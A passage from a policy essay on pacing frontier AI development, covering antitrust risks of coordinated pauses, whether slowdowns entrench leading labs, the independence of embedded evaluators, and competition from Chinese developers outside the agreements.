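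Lifland welcomes the waiting period as practice but wants a longer one. He also favours a cap on the compute that labs spend on AI research, which would restrict experiments as well as the final training run. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares the 14-day offer to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour. Häggström supposes that six more generations of Claude follow once self-improvement takes off, in which case the 14-day waits would add 84 days in total.

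### The antitrust problem

A slowdown is easier to arrange among a few competitors, but it also looks more like a cartel. American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict competition, which could include agreeing to improve their products more slowly. On 18 September, days after Altman publicly agreed with Amodei, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

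Companies may lawfully reach the same decision independently, so the subscribers would have to show that the four had agreed on something. Conditional offers are harder to judge. Lawfare quotes a leading company as saying that it would expect to slow down or pause "if other developers at or near the frontier also did so", provided this could be verified. That is a sensible position for a company that fears being overtaken, but it also resembles an invitation to make a deal. Lawfare argues that legal uncertainty discourages labs from working together on safety, and that this problem is most acute for a coordinated pause.

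The problem was familiar before 2026. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal, describes four ways for developers to stop work when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities:

- Each developer decides for itself, under public pressure.
- Developers agree in advance to pause together.
- They all hire the same auditor and agree to pause if any model fails.
- The law requires them to run the tests and pause.

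The second and third options carry the most antitrust risk because they require competitors to agree. The first requires no agreement but leaves each lab free to continue. A legal requirement solves both problems, which is a good reason for Amodei to seek legislation as well as voluntary pacing.

Until there is such a law, the labs could ask for an exemption, as Amodei did when he asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. Altman said safety work doesn't need to wait for a waiver. He is probably right about much of it, since labs can share test results or warn one another about incidents without agreeing to hold back a product. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, also sees value in joint testing and pooled resources, but warns that fear of an investigation can deter even clearly beneficial cooperation.

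In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption "a ruse". According to *AI & Antitrust* (2026), by the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, most antitrust experts who answered the Chamber's questions also opposed a formal exemption but would welcome guidance from regulators instead.

Regulators could issue guidance on which safety talks are acceptable without giving labs a general licence to cooperate, and could revise it quickly. This would work well for sharing test results. But guidance describes how regulators plan to enforce the law and doesn't normally stop private customers from suing, so labs that agreed to limit their progress would still risk suits like the subscribers'. If the experts are right to reject an exemption, labs can coordinate on safety methods while a government sets the pace of development.

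### Would a slowdown protect the leaders?

Some critics think the leading labs want to slow down because they are ahead. Allyn (2026), in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, reports the concern that a slowdown would consolidate the frontier labs' power just as many others were trying to catch up. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* argues that Amodei's fears conveniently crush his competition. Thompson, in *Frontier Overhangs* (2026), accepts that the labs may be sincere but thinks they would also gain strategically from more time to deal with the consequences of their models' rapid progress.

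A slowdown that applied only to the leading developers would help their smaller rivals catch up, unless those rivals depend on copying the leaders' latest models. By Raschka's measure, the open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the best closed models in early December. If all the leaders lost six weeks and Kimi's developer lost none, the gap would shrink to 51 days. A fixed limit on capability, like the performance ceilings that Pilz and colleagues describe, would also help rivals catch up, though the leaders might keep their commercial advantage.

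Entrenchment becomes more likely if the rules impose large fixed costs on everyone. Anthropic can easily afford mandatory tests and a team of resident evaluators, but a start-up may not be able to. Lawfare responds to the charge of entrenchment by noting that Amodei has repeatedly said regulation should reduce the burdens on smaller companies that aren't at the frontier. His November principles also concern frontier companies. This focus protects a small company until it approaches the frontier, when it would have to pay for the same tests as Anthropic with much less revenue. Subsidised testing could reduce that burden without exempting dangerous models.

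The suspicion about motives is reasonable, since Anthropic was preparing to sell shares when Amodei wrote the first essay, but a proposal can serve its author's interests and still reduce the danger. OpenAI's proposal describes competition as a way to prevent concentrated power, which is the other side of the problem. In September Altman also warned against a few entities controlling AI, according to Kanchwala, in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*.

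### Who should check the labs?

A different objection is that companies should not police themselves, however good their intentions. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) believes Amodei is sincere but thinks his concern comes second to his commercial ambitions. Karpf also thinks Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, and that the company could revise them whenever they got in its way.

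Karpf's best argument concerns the embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but banks admit those supervisors because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. If the labs' investors paid them as well as the labs pay their own staff, the evaluators would depend on the people they were checking. If they earned a fifth as much, they would eventually apply for jobs at the lab. He compares the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, and quotes another critic's complaint that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

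Amodei answers part of this in his sequel. He now says outright that self-regulation isn't enough, and he wants a law that compels every frontier company to admit evaluators and lets the government block a model. He had already asked governments in the September essay to impose the first step on other labs. But Karpf's criticism still applies to the current arrangement, since Anthropic can end it. Any law would also need to address Karpf's questions about pay and independence. For example, a regulator could charge the labs a fee and hire the evaluators itself.

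Voluntary evaluators may still be useful in the meantime. They couldn't force a lab to keep its promises, but they could report a breach that outsiders would otherwise miss, such as a lab using a new model for research on the tenth day of a 14-day wait.

### Developers outside the agreements

No Chinese developer signed the White House accord, and China stayed out of the Paris Call. Competition from Chinese labs is the most obvious limit on how long American labs could wait. Amodei hoped for an extra year or two of safety research, but the best open-weight Chinese models are only a few months behind. If American labs stopped improving their models for a year and Chinese labs continued at their current pace, the Chinese labs would probably take the lead.

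Amodei would slow China as well. He would combine American regulation with stronger export controls, a block on China's remote use of foreign data centres, better protection against theft and a crackdown on distillation. A shortage of compute already severely restricts Chinese labs, and they would have fewer new American models to learn from if the leading labs slowed down. These measures could lengthen the time available, but nobody can say by how much, and better algorithms would keep shortening it.

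Lifland doesn't think this is enough. He expects that making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead. He therefore wants the United States to pause AI research soon and then seek an international deal, with MIRI's draft treaty as one model. If China proved determined to race regardless, he would let American development resume as slowly as possible. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because he doesn't want an authoritarian state to build powerful AI first. He supports talks, though, and praised the White House for arranging a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could help contain an accident, but it doesn't limit either country's training.

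The number of outsiders will also grow if a limit lasts, because cheaper training will let developers with smaller budgets reach the leaders' present capability. The few labs now at the frontier would then have to bring these newcomers into their agreement or find another way to stop them from exceeding the limit.
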